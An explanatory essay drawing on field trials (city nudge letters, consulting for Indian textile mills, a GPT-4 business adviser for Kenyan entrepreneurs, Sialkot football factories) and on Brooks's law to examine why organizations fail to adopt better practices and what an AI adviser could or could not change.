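The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, using the ten cities that had trials of both kinds. This comparison removes any differences between cities, including any tendency for those that already sent letters to be better run. After further adjustments for policy area, the seniority of the staff involved and other features of the trials, the gap was 60 points, with a standard error of 15 points.

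A city can still have one competent department and one weak one. As a rough measure of a department's capacity, the researchers counted the forms it put online and how often it changed them. They found no difference between departments in the trials and their counterparts in similar cities. This weaker test indicates that the participating departments were ordinary, but the ones with existing messages were somewhat more likely to post forms, so they may have been better at communicating in general.

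DellaVigna and colleagues favour organizational inertia as the explanation. They divide adoption into two decisions, whether to send anything and what it should contain. A department that sends a yearly tax letter has already made the first decision and only has to change the text. For a new letter, somebody must find the staff, the address list and a place in the calendar every time. If this explanation is right, cities that did not adopt a new message should have sent nothing, rather than a different version, and that is what happened in every case.

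Evidence should also matter more once the first decision has been made. Where a message already existed, cities adopted 90 per cent of the designs with significant results and 45 per cent of the others. Combined with the totals in the table, these rates imply that, among designs with significant results, cities adopted nine of the ten for existing messages but only one of the 23 for new ones.

The researchers estimate that the adopted designs improved the cities' outcomes by an average of 0.89 percentage points across the trials. Adopting every design with a positive effect would have improved them by 2.70 points. For existing messages the cities gained 2.31 of a possible 3.24 points, and for new ones 0.32 of a possible 2.48. These estimates assume that the effects would last in later years. They also use the best-performing version from each trial, which tends to overstate effects because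 some versions perform best by luck.

Other research gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Michael Kremer and colleagues found that projects funded by the American aid agency USAID were three times as likely to spread widely if they used an existing distribution network, though those networks may also have cost less. In the studies that DellaVigna and colleagues compare, adoption rates range from zero at an American car-rental firm to 54 per cent for Chinese policy experiments, with Pakistani football makers and Indian textile mills in between.

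### Fitting advice to a routine

It would therefore help an adviser to find out what an organization already does before recommending anything. A city that wants people to pay their water bills on time might print the new wording on the bill instead of sending a separate reminder. The study's figures allow the effect of such a choice to be roughly estimated. If an adviser made every design twice as effective and cities went on adopting them as before, the average gain would rise from 0.89 points to 1.78. It would rise to about 1.92 if the adviser instead left the designs alone but moved the new messages into existing mailings, and cities then achieved 71 per cent of the possible gain, as they did with their other existing messages. The second estimate assumes that a message works as well in a crowded bill as it does alone, which may not be true.

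An organization that reuses an old routine also repeats the habits that go with it. A plan to hide the missiles in Cuba would have had to list each change to the construction teams' usual practice, such as covering the launchers from the first day and working at night. Each change is a small new task, and someone has to check that people do it. Much of the detail needed to write that list may exist only in the way the workers do their jobs.

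A leader who accepts the advice also has to decide whose other work can wait. DellaVigna and colleagues asked city officials what would most help them to adopt a successful nudge. The officials put priority from decision-makers first, ahead of extra staff, training and money, and rated stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One explained that evaluation was an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs, so it became a lower priority unless a manager expected it.

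That decision is easier in an emergency. Kennedy did not have to persuade anyone that missiles in Cuba deserved attention. This is one reason to be careful about applying the results of low-stakes letters to a crisis. Another is that the cities had already sent all 52 new messages once, during the trials, and most of the cities then failed to continue. A government in a crisis may need to do something only once, but it has only days to organize it, and a mistake can do far more harm than an unpaid fine. The trials give only a hint of how often people fail to do something new even once. The Behavioural Insights Team began 27 other trials with cities and abandoned them before completion because of logistical or bureaucratic obstacles, even though its specialists were there to help.

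## Expert advice to Indian textile mills and AI advice to Kenyan businesses

A firm that passes over a better way of working loses money, while a city department loses little by passing over a better letter. Yet good methods don't seem to spread quickly through an industry, even though competitors should eventually drive out the firms that don't adopt them. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) cites figures showing that even among American plants making products as uniform as cement, block ice and white bread, those at the 90th percentile are about twice as productive as those at the 10th.

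Economists long doubted that management explained much of the gap. A factory that looks badly run may be making sensible choices, because where wages are low, mending faulty cloth can cost less than preventing the faults. Management is also hard to measure. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen developed a method that grew into the World Management Survey. Interviewers ask a plant's managers how they monitor work, set targets and reward people, then score 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). According to *How Management Practices Differ Across Firms and Countries*, a blog post about the survey, firms with higher scores are larger and more productive, grow faster and are more likely to survive.

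Bloom and Eifert's paper reports that 751 American manufacturers had an average management score of 3.33. Indian firms of similar size averaged 2.69, about the same as firms in Brazil and China, and a long tail of very badly run firms pulled the Indian average down. These figures can't show that good management causes good results, since a successful firm may have more money to spend on managers. To test for causation, researchers had to change the practices in some firms and leave others alone.

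### Five months of help near Mumbai

Between 2008 and 2010, Bloom and four co-authors studied the effect of expert advice on firms that weave cotton cloth near Mumbai. They found 66 suitable firms with 100 to 1,000 employees, and an international consultancy offered each one free advice. Thirty-four were interested and 17 agreed to take part. The firms that refused mostly said that they needed no help or couldn't spare their senior managers for a day a week. Some may also have wanted to hide irregular tax affairs from outsiders.

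The 17 firms were all family-owned, had been in business for about 20 years and employed about 270 people on average. J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarizes randomized trials, describes dirty, disorganized factory floors where 19 per cent of the workforce spent its time checking and mending cloth. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that 93 per cent of the plants that later received the full programme already recorded defects. But only 29 per cent looked at the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way of acting on them.

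The consultants chose 38 practices that are normal in American, European and Japanese factories. Most are simple, such as servicing the looms on a schedule, writing down why each machine stopped, and meeting every day to discuss defects.

All 20 plants in the trial received a one-month diagnosis that ended with detailed recommendations. Fourteen of them, in 11 randomly chosen firms, then received four more months of help. A consultant worked with each plant's managers to introduce the recommended practices and adjust them until employees could carry them out easily. The other six plants received only the recommendations and, later, some light advice in return for their data. The 17 firms also owned eight plants that received no consulting, for a total of 28.

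The trial therefore compared good written advice with the same kind of advice plus months of help in following it. By August 2010, the plants with extra help were using, on average, about 14 more of the 38 practices than before, while the plants with recommendations alone were using four or five more. More than 100 other mills around Mumbai made no change on average, so the recommendations alone probably had some effect, but only about a third as much as recommendations with help.

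In the version of the study published in 2013, Bloom and colleagues estimated that productivity, meaning output for a given quantity of labour, equipment and materials, rose by 17 per cent in the first year. Output rose by about 9 per cent because the mills scrapped less cloth and their looms stood idle less often. The rest of the gain came from holding less stock and needing fewer people to mend fabric. The comparison plants had also been through the diagnosis, so the 17 per cent mostly measures the value of help with the recommendations. The exact figure is uncertain because the study covered only 20 plants, although the researchers had about 100 weeks of data from each and used statistical tests suited to small samples.

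The researchers estimated that the changes added $325,000 a year to each mill's profits. At commercial rates the consulting would have cost about $250,000, so a mill that paid the full price would have recovered it in about nine months.

### Why the owners had not done it already

Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners had not adopted such profitable practices mainly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of practices such as setting a target level for stocks of yarn, and others knew of a practice but did not believe it would help. Many said their quality matched that of other local firms, which was probably true and gave them no reason to think it could be better.

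PEDL (2017), a review from a research programme on firms in poorer countries, reports that managers often don't know how well managed their own firm is. Offering help to anyone who asks doesn't easily fix this. *Who Wants to Improve their Management?* (2023) describes a failed experiment in which researchers offered firms free mentoring, and reports that the worst-managed firms were the least likely to apply.

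Badly run mills survived competition because well-run ones could not easily grow. The International Growth Centre (2011) notes that Indian owners kept the key management jobs in the family, so a firm could run only as many plants as a few relatives had time to manage. When one owner in the trial died without a close male relative to take over, his widow decided to sell the business for its land.

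Even the owners who had agreed to take part were slow to act. Many directors doubted the recommendations at first, and the consultants often began with the easiest changes in one corner of a factory, then moved on to harder ones after the directors had seen results. Bloom and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the time needed to win the directors' confidence. A leader who accepted an adviser's recommendations from the start would save that time, though the plant's managers and workers might still want to see a pilot first.

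### The mills nine years later

The researchers returned in January 2017 with the same consultancy. Two of them had once worked at a leading management consultancy, where the common view was that such improvements last about three years. The seven team members had each written down a prediction, and on average they expected the plants that had received the full programme to be using 40 per cent of the practices. Those plants were using 46 per cent, down from 60 per cent in 2011 but well above the 25 per cent they had started with, so they had lost two-fifths of their gain. The plants that had received only recommendations had risen from 28 to 40 per cent and then fallen to 32 per cent, losing two-thirds of a much smaller gain.

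Bloom and colleagues say in their published article that the plants dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. This is consistent with a net loss of two-fifths, because plants also added a few practices after 2011. Some practices lasted much better than others (see the counts below).

| Practice | Plants that took it up | Of these, plants that had dropped it by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording defects by type | 20 | 0 |
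| Tracking the age of yarn stocks | 11 | 0 |
| Preventive maintenance of machines | 10 | 0 |
| Daily meeting with the production team on efficiency | 19 | 3 |
| Monitoring defects every day | 16 | 6 |
| Analysing defects and planning what to do | 14 | 7 |
| Daily meeting on defects | 13 | 7 |
| Displaying standard procedures for quality supervisors | 11 | 10 |
| Displaying written procedures for weaving and its preparation | 7 | 7 |

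Posters of written procedures were the most likely to disappear, but people may have kept following the procedures, since a weaver who knows the job has little use for a notice about it. The losses in quality control matter more. Nearly all the plants still recorded each type of defect in 2017, but only 30 per cent had a plan of action based on the records, down from 70 per cent in 2011. Many mills had partly returned to their old habit of collecting information without using it. Deciding what to do about the defects takes a manager's attention every day, while a clerk can record them as a matter of routine.

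The researchers asked directors and plant managers why they had dropped each practice. In the plants that had received extra help, the arrival of a new plant manager accounted for about 60 per cent of the dropped practices. Across all the plants, nearly 30 per cent were dropped because directors had become too busy with finance, marketing or other businesses, and about a third because they had not seemed worth the trouble. These are people's own explanations, and a manager who has left is easy to blame. But among the plants that had received extra help, scores also fell more in those that had changed managers. Bloom and colleagues cite a similar result from an American experiment in school management, where improvements faded mainly because principals left.

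Executives copied practices between plants without any consultant. In firms that received the full programme, the plants where the consultants had not worked raised their use of the 38 practices by 17.5 percentage points by 2010, a larger rise than in the plants that had a month of diagnosis. By 2017 they had caught up with the plants where the consultants had worked. Hardly any knowledge passed between the firms in the study. It seems to have spread easily where one family controlled both mills and had an interest in passing it on.

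The lasting effect on output is harder to judge because the researchers could not afford to collect production records again, so they counted looms and workers instead. By 2017, looms per employee at the firms that had received help had risen by about 51 per cent from before the trial, relative to the comparison firms. A worker can look after more looms when they break down less often. Using the usual relation between looms and output in local mills, the researchers estimated that output per worker was 35 per cent higher. That estimate assumes the relation also holds for these firms, and it is based on 16 surviving firms. None of the plants kept improving on its own. All those that had received the full programme scored higher in 2011 than in 2008, but those still open in 2017 all scored lower than they had in 2011.

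Consulting has had mixed results elsewhere. Innovation Growth Lab, which gathers evidence from trials of business policy, describes a programme whose small and medium-sized firms still had higher employment after five years. It also describes one in Ghana, where the owners of very small businesses soon went back to their old practices.

### An AI adviser on WhatsApp

Consultants are far too expensive for most of the world's small businesses, but a chatbot costs almost nothing. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested one with 640 business owners in Kenya, recruited through Facebook advertisements. The typical owner was 26, had finished college and had run the business for a year. The businesses included food stalls, poultry farms and clothes shops, and most earned between $15 and $340 a month.

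The researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners unlimited access through WhatsApp to an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They instructed the model to advise Kenyan businesses with little money, answering each question with three to five suggestions, explaining how to carry them out and inviting the owner to pick one to hear more. The other 318 owners received links to International Labour Organization business guides, which they seem to have ignored. All the owners reported their revenue and profit three times before the adviser became available, and 97 per cent completed all four surveys in the two months or so afterwards.

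On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary between businesses), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. A modest gain like those from ordinary business training is still possible, but the interval rules out the gains of about 0.5 that other trials had found when AI helped people with narrower tasks such as writing or answering customers.

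The researchers had planned to look beyond the average effect and compare owners by their results before the trial. Owners below the median did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser than without it. Those above the median did about 15 per cent better, though the evidence for this gain is weaker because its confidence interval just includes zero.

### Who acted on which suggestions

The two groups used the adviser about equally. The median owner who asked it anything sent eight or nine messages, and the two groups asked about similar subjects and received similar answers. In their *Management Science* article, Otis and colleagues therefore conclude that the difference came from which advice the owners chose to carry out.

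They looked for signs of this in the owners' descriptions of what they had changed. Among the weaker businesses, about 41 per cent of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 53 per cent of those with it. The stronger businesses showed no such increase, but owners with the adviser used about a fifth more unusual words than owners of similar businesses without it, which suggests more specific changes. One shop owner began to repair phones and sell gas cylinders, and another put a small hair salon beside an internet café.

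A conversation in the study's appendix shows how a reasonable-sounding suggestion could do harm. A milk seller whose supplier had raised the price asked how to keep customers. One of the adviser's suggestions was to give a free litre to anyone who bought ten, but it did not ask about the seller's margin first. If the seller paid 90 shillings a litre and charged 100, the profit on ten litres would normally be 100 shillings. The free litre would cost 90 of that, leaving 10, so the seller would need ten times as many of these sales to make the same profit.

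The owner of a fast-food stall beside a minibus station handled similar advice differently. When the adviser suggested offering unusual dishes, the owner supplied facts that this first answer had lacked: the dishes would cost more to prepare, and the customers had low or middle incomes. The adviser then suggested cheap local ingredients and smaller portions, and later recommended trying new dishes gradually. Two conversations can illustrate the explanation but can't test it, and Otis and colleagues don't report whether either business earned more as a result.

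The explanation is provisional. About 55 per cent of the stronger businesses without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, a slightly higher share than among the weaker ones with it, so these tactics can't be harmful to everyone. Counting words also doesn't distinguish a well-judged discount from a ruinous one. The researchers changed their explanation after the draft of February 2024, in which they thought the weaker owners had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The finding that the adviser affected the two groups differently is firmer than any account of why. But that finding covers only two months, when an owner may already have paid for advertisements or cut prices but not yet gained new customers.

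GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and developers have since released far more capable models. A current model might well have responded to the milk seller with a question about the margin. The loss among weaker businesses is therefore poor evidence of how today's AI advice would affect them, and even poorer evidence of how a superhuman adviser's would.

### Hours, tailoring and checking

The Kenyan owners had far less help following the advice than the Indian mills did. According to Innovation Growth Lab, consultants in India spent 781 hours on each plant in the full programme and 273 hours on each of the others. If nearly all of the additional hours fell in the full programme's four extra months, each of its plants received almost 30 hours of consulting a week during those months.

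| | Indian mills, recommendations only | Indian mills, with extra help | Kenyan businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 273 hours per plant | 781 hours per plant | Usually 8 or 9 messages from the owner |
| Who fitted the advice to the business | Consultants, after a month on site | Consultants and plant managers, over five months | The owner, by describing the business and choosing among suggestions |
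| Who made sure it happened | The firm | A consultant together with the plant's managers | The owner |
| Cost to the researchers | About $20,000 per plant | About $75,000 per plant | A few dollars per owner |
| Result | 12 points more of the practices in use | 38 points more of the practices in use, and productivity 17% above plants with recommendations only | No detectable average effect |

The two trials differ in too many other ways for the table to prove that contact caused the difference in results. A mill with 270 employees has waste to cut that a one-person stall does not, and the consultants recommended practices with a long record in the same industry. The better evidence comes from within India, where extra help was assigned to firms at random and all of them had the same consultants. But during the extra 500 hours, the consultants persuaded directors, adapted the practices and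 made sure people carried them out, and the trial can't separate the effects of these activities.

A superhuman adviser could choose better recommendations than GPT-4. Suppose the five suggestions in an answer would change a business's profit by −10, −5, 0, 5 and 15 per cent. Owners who choose at random gain 1 per cent on average, which would be hard to detect in a trial. Those with good judgement gain 15 per cent, and those who pick whatever is easiest to start may lose 10. If the adviser worked out the effects and gave only the best suggestion, the owner's judgement in choosing would no longer matter. But the adviser would need to know the owner's costs, customers and skills, and an owner who sends nine messages of about 14 words each has told it very little.

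A superhuman AI could also supply, for a few dollars, the knowledge that the Indian owners lacked. The closest human equivalent is the month of diagnosis, which led to four or five new practices. An AI that stayed in contact could also take on some of the work that lapsed later. If a clerk sent it the defect records each evening, it could analyze them and propose a remedy by morning, so no manager would need to study the figures. Somebody would still have to stop the loom, change the part and speak to the weaver.

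The directors' time is harder to replace. In India they gave the programme at least a day a week, and practices lapsed when other business took up their time. Good records can reduce this burden, because owners who could see what was happening in their plants let plant managers make more decisions about hiring, investment and pay. But a mill that relies more on its plant manager also has more to lose when that person leaves. The consultants had gone by then, whereas an AI adviser could still have explained each practice and the reasons for it to the new manager. That might have saved some of the practices, if the new manager was willing to run the plant as the old one had.

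## Workers who blocked a better cutting method in Pakistan's football factories

The consultants in the Indian mills had to persuade directors who doubted their advice. In Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose factories make about 30 million footballs a year, some workers had good reason to keep their employers doubtful about a better cutting method.

In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues report that they invented a better cutting tool, gave it to some of the city's 135 football makers and planned to study how it spread to the others. Hardly any of the first firms used it, so the researchers had to change the study.

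### Twenty-two more pentagons per sheet

Most footballs have 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. A cutter places a die, a metal blade in the shape of the panels, on a sheet of artificial leather and brings a hydraulic press down on it. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so an experienced cutter wastes about 8 per cent of the sheet when cutting them. Pentagons leave gaps, so he wastes 20 to 24 per cent with the usual die.

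The researchers first paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but he failed. Then one of them noticed a different layout in an online video of a Chinese factory. He and an architect designed a die that offset the pentagons in the same way, and later learned that mathematicians had already identified the pattern as the densest known packing. The new die raised the yield from about 250 pentagons per sheet to 272.

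The new die reduced a typical firm's total costs by about 1 per cent. If the firm paid its cutters for twice as much time on the pentagons, it would still save 0.82 per cent, a worthwhile saving in an industry with profit margins of about 8 per cent. The median firm could save $413 a month and recover the full cost of switching in 43 days.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and demonstrated it until each firm's own cutter got 272 pentagons from a sheet. Another 18 firms received $300 in cash, and 79 received nothing. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with the new die, as had one firm that received nothing. The 35 firms had been given the die for free and had seen it work, so neither its price nor ignorance of it can explain why so few used it.

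### Who gained and who lost

More than 90 per cent of the firms paid their cutters by the piece. Cutters had to place the new die more carefully, which slowed them down, at least while they were learning. In timed tests they averaged 2 minutes 52 seconds per sheet with the new die, compared with about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. Each sheet yielded more pentagons, so the time per pentagon rose by only about 17 per cent. If pentagons take up a third of cutting time, as the researchers assumed, a cutter working at that speed would finish about 5 per cent fewer balls in a day and earn 5 per cent less, while the owner kept all the savings on leather. Before he had practised, the cutter might reasonably have feared a larger loss.

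Marketplace's *We don't hate change, sometimes change hates us* (2014) quotes a cutter who told his firm's owner that the die was not going to work. The cutter explained to the reporter that the die meant lower daily wages for cutters.

The research team also saw a cutter at another firm understate the new die's benefit to the owner, who believed it gave only two to four extra pentagons per sheet. The cutter privately told the team that he could get 10 to 12 extra, but when the owner came in and asked, he said "only 2 to 4". The owner then told him to cut a sheet in front of everyone, and he produced 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes. The firm later adopted the die.

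When the researchers asked 18 firms why they weren't using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. The one firm that adopted the die without being given one was among the few that paid a monthly salary with a performance bonus. That firm is one of the largest in the city and eventually bought 40 dies.

Atkin and colleagues use a small model to explain why an owner may listen to his cutters about a new tool even though he knows they are paid by the piece. Owner and cutters both want to reject a tool that is slower and no cheaper to use, and both want to adopt one that is faster at the same cost. They disagree only about a tool that is slower but saves material. If such tools are rare, the owner does well to follow the cutters' advice, even though it will occasionally mislead him.

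Sialkot's experience with an earlier tool supports this account. In 1994, firms began replacing dies that cut one pentagon at a time with dies that cut two. The new dies made cutters faster but saved no leather. All 14 owners who could remember the timing said they had adopted them within six months of hearing about them, and 23 of 24 owners recalled no resistance from cutters.

The owners could have offered to make up the lost wages at little expense, because cutting accounts for less than 1 per cent of the cost of a ball. But piece rates in Sialkot rarely changed. Ten of 24 firms kept their head cutter's rate the same for 13 months while prices rose by 8.4 per cent. When asked why they had not tied pay to the new die, owners most often said that workers would then expect further incentives. Others thought workers would find it unfair, or had never considered it. Most cutters felt it was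 not their place to suggest such a change.

### A month's pay for an honest demonstration

In September 2013 the researchers tested their explanation on the 31 firms that had received the die and still made footballs. They reminded every firm of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. In 15 randomly chosen firms they also told the owner about the conflict over pay and offered bonuses of about a month's earnings to two workers: $150 to a cutter and $120 to a printer, who had to adjust his work slightly to the new panels. To receive the full bonus, the worker had to show the owner within a month that he could use the new die well.

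Ten of the 15 firms accepted, including two that were already using the die. Five of the other eight adopted it within six months. Of the 16 firms that received only the reminder, 13 were not yet using the die. None of those 13 adopted it in the first six months, and one did in the next six.

After adjusting for firm size and earlier use, the researchers estimate that the offer raised the chance that a firm used the die by 32 percentage points. Because there were so few firms that a handful of decisions could have changed the result, they recalculated the effect for every way they could have divided the firms between the two groups. Of almost 26 million divisions, none produced a larger effect. The estimate after a year was 27 points, with weaker statistical support.

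The payments probably did not work simply by covering the cost of switching. They came to $320 per firm, including $50 for the owner's expenses, which was less than the median firm would save in a month. For nine-tenths of the firms that had not adopted the die, known costs alone would have justified refusing it only if the firm faced an interest rate of at least 13.8 per cent a month. Firms reported rates of 9 to 25 per cent a year. The effect of the bonus is harder to separate from the rest of the offer, because the same owners also heard an explanation of the conflict and watched a worker demonstrate the die. The experiment shows that the package as a whole worked, and the bonus probably gave the cutter a reason to show his real speed.

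### When a worker cooperates

Economists call the gap between the cutter and the owner a principal-agent problem. The principal gives an order, and the agent who carries it out has other interests or knows more than the principal does. In its simplest form, the agent cooperates when

*b* + *p* × *F* > *L* + *e*

Here *b* is the extra pay for cooperating, *p* is the chance that the principal notices a refusal, *F* is the penalty for refusing, *L* is the income the agent loses by cooperating, and *e* is the value he puts on the extra effort.

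In an example with invented numbers, a cutter earns 1,000 rupees a day, and a new tool would reduce his earnings by 100 rupees and require extra care that he values at 20. The tool saves the owner 400 rupees of material a day. If the cutter avoids using it, he has a one in ten chance of being punished by losing 500 rupees' worth of work, an expected loss of 50 rupees. With no extra pay, he avoids the tool because that loss is smaller than the 120 rupees that using it would cost him. If the owner pays him a supplement of 80 rupees for using the tool, the supplement and the avoided punishment are together worth 130 rupees to him, so he uses it. The owner still keeps 320 rupees of the saving.

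The owner could instead supervise the cutter more closely. If the chance of detection rises to three in ten, the expected penalty becomes 150 rupees and the cutter complies without a supplement. This is worth doing only if the extra supervision costs less than 80 rupees a day. Software that monitors workers may make supervision that cheap more common. A single payment can also be enough if the cutter's loss is temporary. If he regains his old speed after 25 working days, a payment of more than 1,750 rupees would cover his loss of 70 rupees a day, and the owner would earn it back in less than five days.

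Both sides can gain from such a bargain, but the owner has to know that it exists. If the cutter convinces him that the tool saves only 60 rupees a day, he won't offer a supplement of 80 because he would expect to lose money.

### Presidents and partner armies

A head of government has the same difficulty with subordinates who are much harder to pay or punish. In *Presidential Power* (1960), the political scientist Richard Neustadt recounted President Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to being obeyed, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened. The heads of American departments also answer to Congress, which controls their budgets, and to the groups their departments serve. Neustadt concluded that a president's real power is to persuade these people that what he wants from them is also in their own interest.

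Some presidential orders do take effect at once, such as Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951. Neustadt noticed that in these cases everyone knew the president had made the decision himself, the order was clear and public, nobody doubted his right to give it, and the people who received it controlled everything they needed to carry it out. The Oakland jobs programme met few of these conditions, since the airline and the Port did not work for the federal government. Neustadt also thought that a president usually resorts to a direct command after persuasion has failed, and that doing so harms him politically.

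The gap can be even wider between allied governments. The United States often trains, advises and equips another country's army, hoping to avoid deploying many of its own troops. Biddle, Macdonald and Baker (2018) find in *Small Footprint, Small Payoff* that such help usually improves the partner's army only modestly, and only if American policy is intrusive and conditional, which it rarely is.

Biddle's *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations* (2017) explains why a government might not want help building a capable army. In many countries that receive this aid, the leader's greatest danger is a coup by his own officers. He protects himself by promoting loyal men over competent ones, letting officers profit from corruption, and dividing command so that nobody can organize against him. American advisers ask him to stop doing all this. In the inequality, *L* is his office and perhaps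 his life, and no plausible amount of aid makes up for losing them.

Advisers also find it hard to see what happens to their help. A small mission has few people to notice that equipment has reached the black market or that places on a training course have gone to the leader's favourites. Tying aid to results doesn't solve this, because an army that loses a battle may have been badly led or just unlucky. The more firmly Washington assures a partner of its support, the less the partner believes threats to withdraw aid. But a partner that does believe them may doubt that the Americans would help if reform provoked a coup.

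Iraq is Biddle's main example. Between 2003 and 2011 the United States spent more than $25 billion on the Iraqi security forces and assigned tens of thousands of people to train and advise them. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki, who was competing for power mostly with other Shiite politicians, replaced apolitical officers with loyalists as the Americans left. In June 2014 the army collapsed at Mosul when a much smaller force of Islamic State fighters attacked.

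South Korea's army improved greatly after the North invaded in 1950. President Syngman Rhee suddenly had more to fear from conquest than from his own generals, so he now wanted an effective army, as the Americans did. The Americans also took command of his forces, controlled units' budgets, promoted young and competent officers, and threatened to withdraw weapons from units that performed badly. By January 1953 South Korean troops held 59 per cent of the front line. The shared danger and the strict control came at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. Three years of fighting must also have taught the army a great deal. Ukraine's Western-trained brigades also served a government facing invasion, so a conflict between its aims and its backers' aims probably explains less of their poor results.

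### What an adviser could work out and what it would have to be told

A superhuman adviser would very likely have foreseen the cutters' resistance in Sialkot. The researchers expected firms to adopt the die quickly and did not systematically ask them about obstacles until nearly a year after handing it out. But writers on factory work had described since the 1890s how piece-rate workers hide what they know about faster methods. An adviser that applied this to the cutters' pay could have proposed the bonus in the first week.

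A superhuman AI could also compare several ways of paying workers. Abolishing piece rates would have removed the cutters' objection, but workers on fixed pay may produce less. Freeman and Kleiner found that when an American shoe manufacturer made this change in the 1990s, productivity fell but profits rose, because savings on labour and other costs outweighed the lost productivity. For partner armies, an adviser might recommend starting with small special forces units. Biddle notes that governments in the Philippines and South Vietnam tolerated professional training for such units more readily than for their regular armies, because a small unit is less of a threat to those in power.

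An AI adviser would depend on facts from people who may have reasons to distort them. Sometimes it could detect this by calculation. Given the dimensions of the sheet and the panels, it could have told the owner that 272 pentagons would fit and that a report of two to four extra ones must be wrong. It couldn't calculate how fast the cutter could work, and a cutter who expects a test to determine his future pay has a reason to work slowly. Asking several cutters separately would help little if they all stood to lose. The bonus avoided this problem by making an honest demonstration worth more to the cutter than a dishonest one, though one cutter turned it down because he expected trouble afterwards and no share of the savings.

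His suspicion was reasonable, because once a worker has revealed that a tool is profitable, the owner may prefer to keep the whole gain. The researchers made their own promise believable by paying a third of the bonus in advance, and in most cases they paid the workers directly. An AI that only gives advice has no money to do this. It could suggest that the owner sign a contract or deposit the bonus with someone the cutters trust, but the owner would have to agree to be bound.

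Subordinates may also resist because they can't see the reason for an order. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025), a theoretical paper, illustrates this with an episode of *Star Trek* in which an android takes command of a ship and doesn't explain his decisions. An officer who thinks he is taking needless risks challenges him, and accepts the strategy only after seeing it succeed. In Gans's model, people with the same evidence can still disagree about the right choice, and the less they trust the strategist's judgement, the more formal authority matters. Gans calls the paper's picture of AI a caricature and doesn't test the model on real organizations, but the suggestion that an AI's authority should grow as people see it succeed seems sensible.

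Explanations would have had a limited effect in Sialkot because the cutters already understood why the owner should want the die. At most, somebody could have reassured them that with practice they would be only slightly slower than before. Explanation helps more when people would support a plan if they understood it, but a military plan may have to stay secret, and a superhuman one may be too complicated to explain in the time available. A cutter can count his panels at the end of the day, but an officer ordered to hold an apparently useless hill may not learn whether the order made sense until the battle is over, after he has had to decide how many of his soldiers to risk for it.

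## IBM's OS/360 and the cost of coordinating more people

Even when workers all want a plan to succeed, they have to fit their work together. The time and effort they spend on this, rather than on the work itself, is the coordination cost. It was very high when IBM wrote OS/360, the operating system for a new family of computers, in the 1960s. An operating system runs a computer's other programs and divides its memory among them. Frederick Brooks managed the project during its main design period in 1964 and 1965, and looked back on it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975).

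At the peak, more than 1,000 people worked on OS/360, including programmers, writers, clerks and machine operators. Brooks puts the total effort between 1963 and 1966 at about 5,000 person-years. The system was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. It did not perform very well until several releases after the first.

Brooks blamed part of the trouble on his own decision. Before anyone could write the main control program, somebody had to write a specification of exactly how the system would behave for its users. The head of a ten-person design group said his people could do this properly in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers said his people could do it on time and would otherwise sit idle. Brooks gave the programmers the job. They finished three months late, when the small group would have finished, and their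 specification was much worse. Brooks estimated that its inconsistencies added a year to debugging.

If all 150 people worked on it full time, they spent 1,500 person-months on a job that a team of ten had expected to do in 100. The team's estimate was never tested, and Brooks was judging his own mistake years later.

### Why more people can make a project later

Brooks drew on such experiences to formulate what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an outrageous oversimplification, and it combines several difficulties. People who already know the work have to stop to train newcomers. Some tasks can't be divided, as when a programmer can't look for the next fault until somebody has fixed the last one. People whose tasks depend on one another also have to spend time talking.

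The effect of training depends on how much work is left. In Brooks's main example, three programmers expect to finish a job of 12 person-months in four months, but the first quarter of it takes them two months. If the rest of the estimate is sound, nine person-months remain, and the three would finish at the end of month five. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends the third month training them. The other two complete two person-months of work that month, which leaves seven person-months for a team of five. The five need another 1.4 months, so they finish about 18 days earlier than the original three would have.

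Brooks nevertheless concludes that the product would be just as late, because dividing the job five ways instead of three wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. The waste and extra testing would have to total three person-months, a quarter of the original job, for this to be true, but he offers no measurement of either.

Brooks's law is more likely to hold near the end of a project. If three person-months of work remained, the original team would need one month, while a team that stopped to train two newcomers would need 1.2 months. With these numbers, training alone delays the project whenever less than 4.5 person-months of work remain.

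The need to talk grows with the size of the whole team. Each of *n* people can talk to *n* − 1 others, and since this counts every pair twice,

pairs = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

A team of 10 people has 45 possible pairs and a team of 20 has 190, so doubling the team more than quadruples the number of pairs. The 1,000 people who worked on OS/360 formed 499,500 pairs, though most of those pairs never needed to speak to each other.

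Suppose that everyone works 40 hours a week and every pair of people needs to talk for an hour a week. Ten people then spend nine hours each in conversation and have 310 hours left between them for work. Twenty people have 420 hours left, the 21st adds nothing, and a team of 30 has only 330. If each pair needs only six minutes a week, the total keeps rising until the team has about 200 members. The right size for a team therefore depends mostly on how much time its members need to spend talking to one another.

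Dividing the work well reduces that need. Teams can work separately if they have fixed interfaces, which are agreed descriptions of what each part of the product will provide to the others. In the table below, 20 people talk freely within their teams, and one representative from each team talks to the other representatives.

| Arrangement of 20 people | Pairs within teams | Pairs of representatives | Total |
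|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| 2 teams of 10 | 90 | 1 | 91 |
| 4 teams of 5 | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| 5 teams of 4 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
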